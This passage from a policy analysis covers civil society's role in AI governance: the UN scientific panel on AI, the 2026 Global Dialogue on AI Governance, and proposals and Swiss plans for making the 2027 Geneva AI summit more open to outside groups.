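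More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The United Nations reported that the General Assembly appointed the people on the Secretary-General's list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members are 19 women and 21 men, whose backgrounds include civil society, universities and companies.

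The UN panel's selection method is fairer than that of the International AI Safety Report, whose chair picks the writers, and it guarantees a wider spread of countries. In other ways the two are alike. The panel's yearly report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and its members serve as individuals, so someone from a rights group can help draft the report but does not represent the group.

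### The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, non-governmental organisations had to be accredited and register, and people could not attend purely as individuals. That rule keeps numbers down, but it shuts out people who belong to no organisation, such as a gig worker or a resident with a complaint.

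Two ambassadors, from El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the process. They invited outside groups as well as governments to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. They also consulted online, in person and in writing for several months beforehand. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) found that civil society sent more written suggestions than any other group, and that over half of all suggestions came from Asia and Africa. People could also comment on how to run the dialogue. Aneja and Gupta add that it is unclear how far the organisers will use this input.

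Accounts of the attendance differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. One figure may count people who registered and the other people who attended.

Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network that works on internet access and rights, gave a keynote in the high-level governmental segment of the UN Global Dialogue, published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*. Five months earlier, India had excluded civil society from the leaders' day of its summit.

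Five civil society coalitions reviewed the event in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called it an important start, but complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part and that outside groups had few chances to engage directly with governments. Among other things, they asked organisers to confirm speakers and announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, and to give attendees who don't get to speak a way to contribute.

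They also asked the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, including mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. According to CADE, the published summary often refers to human rights, the protection of children and gaps between countries, but CADE's account does not mention bans. Governments were unlikely to agree on bans, since they differed even on the role of human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law.

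Most outside groups therefore took part in the dialogue by speaking, and those that co-chaired a discussion also had some part in shaping the agenda. The two ambassadors were responsible for drafting the summary. The procedure changes for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when the co-chairs must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on priorities for AI governance, "taking into account" what others contribute. Outside groups can thus speak freely when the result is a summary, but governments negotiate alone when the result is an agreement, much as they did at the World Summit in 2003.

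Aneja and Gupta object that the dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want regional meetings with a lasting mandate, and formal ways for evidence from affected communities to inform the dialogue's recommendations. They also regret that the United States, which signed the declaration in Delhi, is absent from the dialogue. Groups that want to influence American policy or companies may still do better at the informal summits, despite their weaker procedures.

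### Proposals for Geneva

The most detailed proposals for the 2027 summit come from the Global Network Initiative and its partner centre at National Law University Delhi. Hickok and colleagues refer to nine priorities, although the published document lists ten:

- regular open consultations on a published timetable
- consultations at events that already exist, especially in Global Majority countries, such as the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa
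- several ways to contribute, including written comments and regional meetings
- working groups, steering committees or expert groups that feed into both the agenda and the drafting of outcomes
- one public place for the roadmap, the calendar, all submissions, and summaries of how they affected decisions
- help with visas and travel costs
- an agenda built around people whom earlier discussions neglected
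- a check on what happened to past commitments
- clear rules on future hosts, and coordination with the UN's work
- lessons from internet governance

Of these, input into drafting and the summaries of how submissions affected decisions would change the most. Input into drafting would move outside groups from the second or third degree to the fourth, if the host let them see the text and negotiate over it. The summaries would not raise anyone's degree, but they would be inexpensive and would let people tell whether taking part had achieved anything. None of the ten would give outside groups a vote on the declaration, which makes the list easier for governments to accept.

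The Swiss groups GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace have also published proposals. Their report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), draws on a roundtable of 42 people on 1 April and 55 written submissions from an online call. Two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate the roundtable, so officials heard the ideas more than a year before the summit. Participants wanted the organisers to explain how they set the agenda and choose whom to invite. Some respondents proposed fast-track visas and payment for people from poorer countries. Others wanted to replace panels with exercises in which people who disagree have to reach a joint position. The report also recommends setting up, before the summit, a way to track results, which no earlier host did.

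The report's lists of participants support the complaint about companies. The invitation-only roundtable included people from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. More than half of the named respondents to the online call worked for companies, among them Google, IBM and Roche. No trade union appears on either list. The organisers may well have wanted a better balance, but an open web form mostly reaches people who already follow the subject, and in Switzerland many of them work in business.

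### What Switzerland has announced

Swiss officials know the internet model well. Thomas Schneider, one of the two ambassadors at the roundtable, used to chair ICANN's committee of governments. At the UN dialogue in July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chaired in 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he called for genuinely multistakeholder processes and said the UN should set an example in its own practices. Rösti's department is leading preparations for the Geneva summit, so campaigners can reasonably ask him to meet the same standard.

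So far the main offer is the "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations that the Swiss Federal Office of Communications says will be open to civil society. ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that at least one event, the Trust Valley Days in Lausanne in September, already had the official label. The event brought together people who work on digital security and trust around Lake Geneva. India gave a similar label to hundreds of events but did not require anyone to read what they produced.

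Switzerland is also preparing a national plan for AI, which digitalswitzerland's *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* describes as the country's central contribution to the summit. The umbrella association for digitalisation coordinates the work "among public, scientific and business actors". This list does not mention civil society, though the association says the drafting is open to public participation.

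The government's August announcements contain no criteria for choosing participants, no date for publishing a draft declaration and no promise to answer submissions. The government still has time to add all three. In early December 2026, Switzerland had a little over six months before the summit, about as long as Brazil took to organise NETmundial. To copy Brazil's method with a longer comment period of four weeks, it would have to publish a draft by early May 2027. The UN dialogue in New York is also in May, so small organisations may have to choose which to work on.
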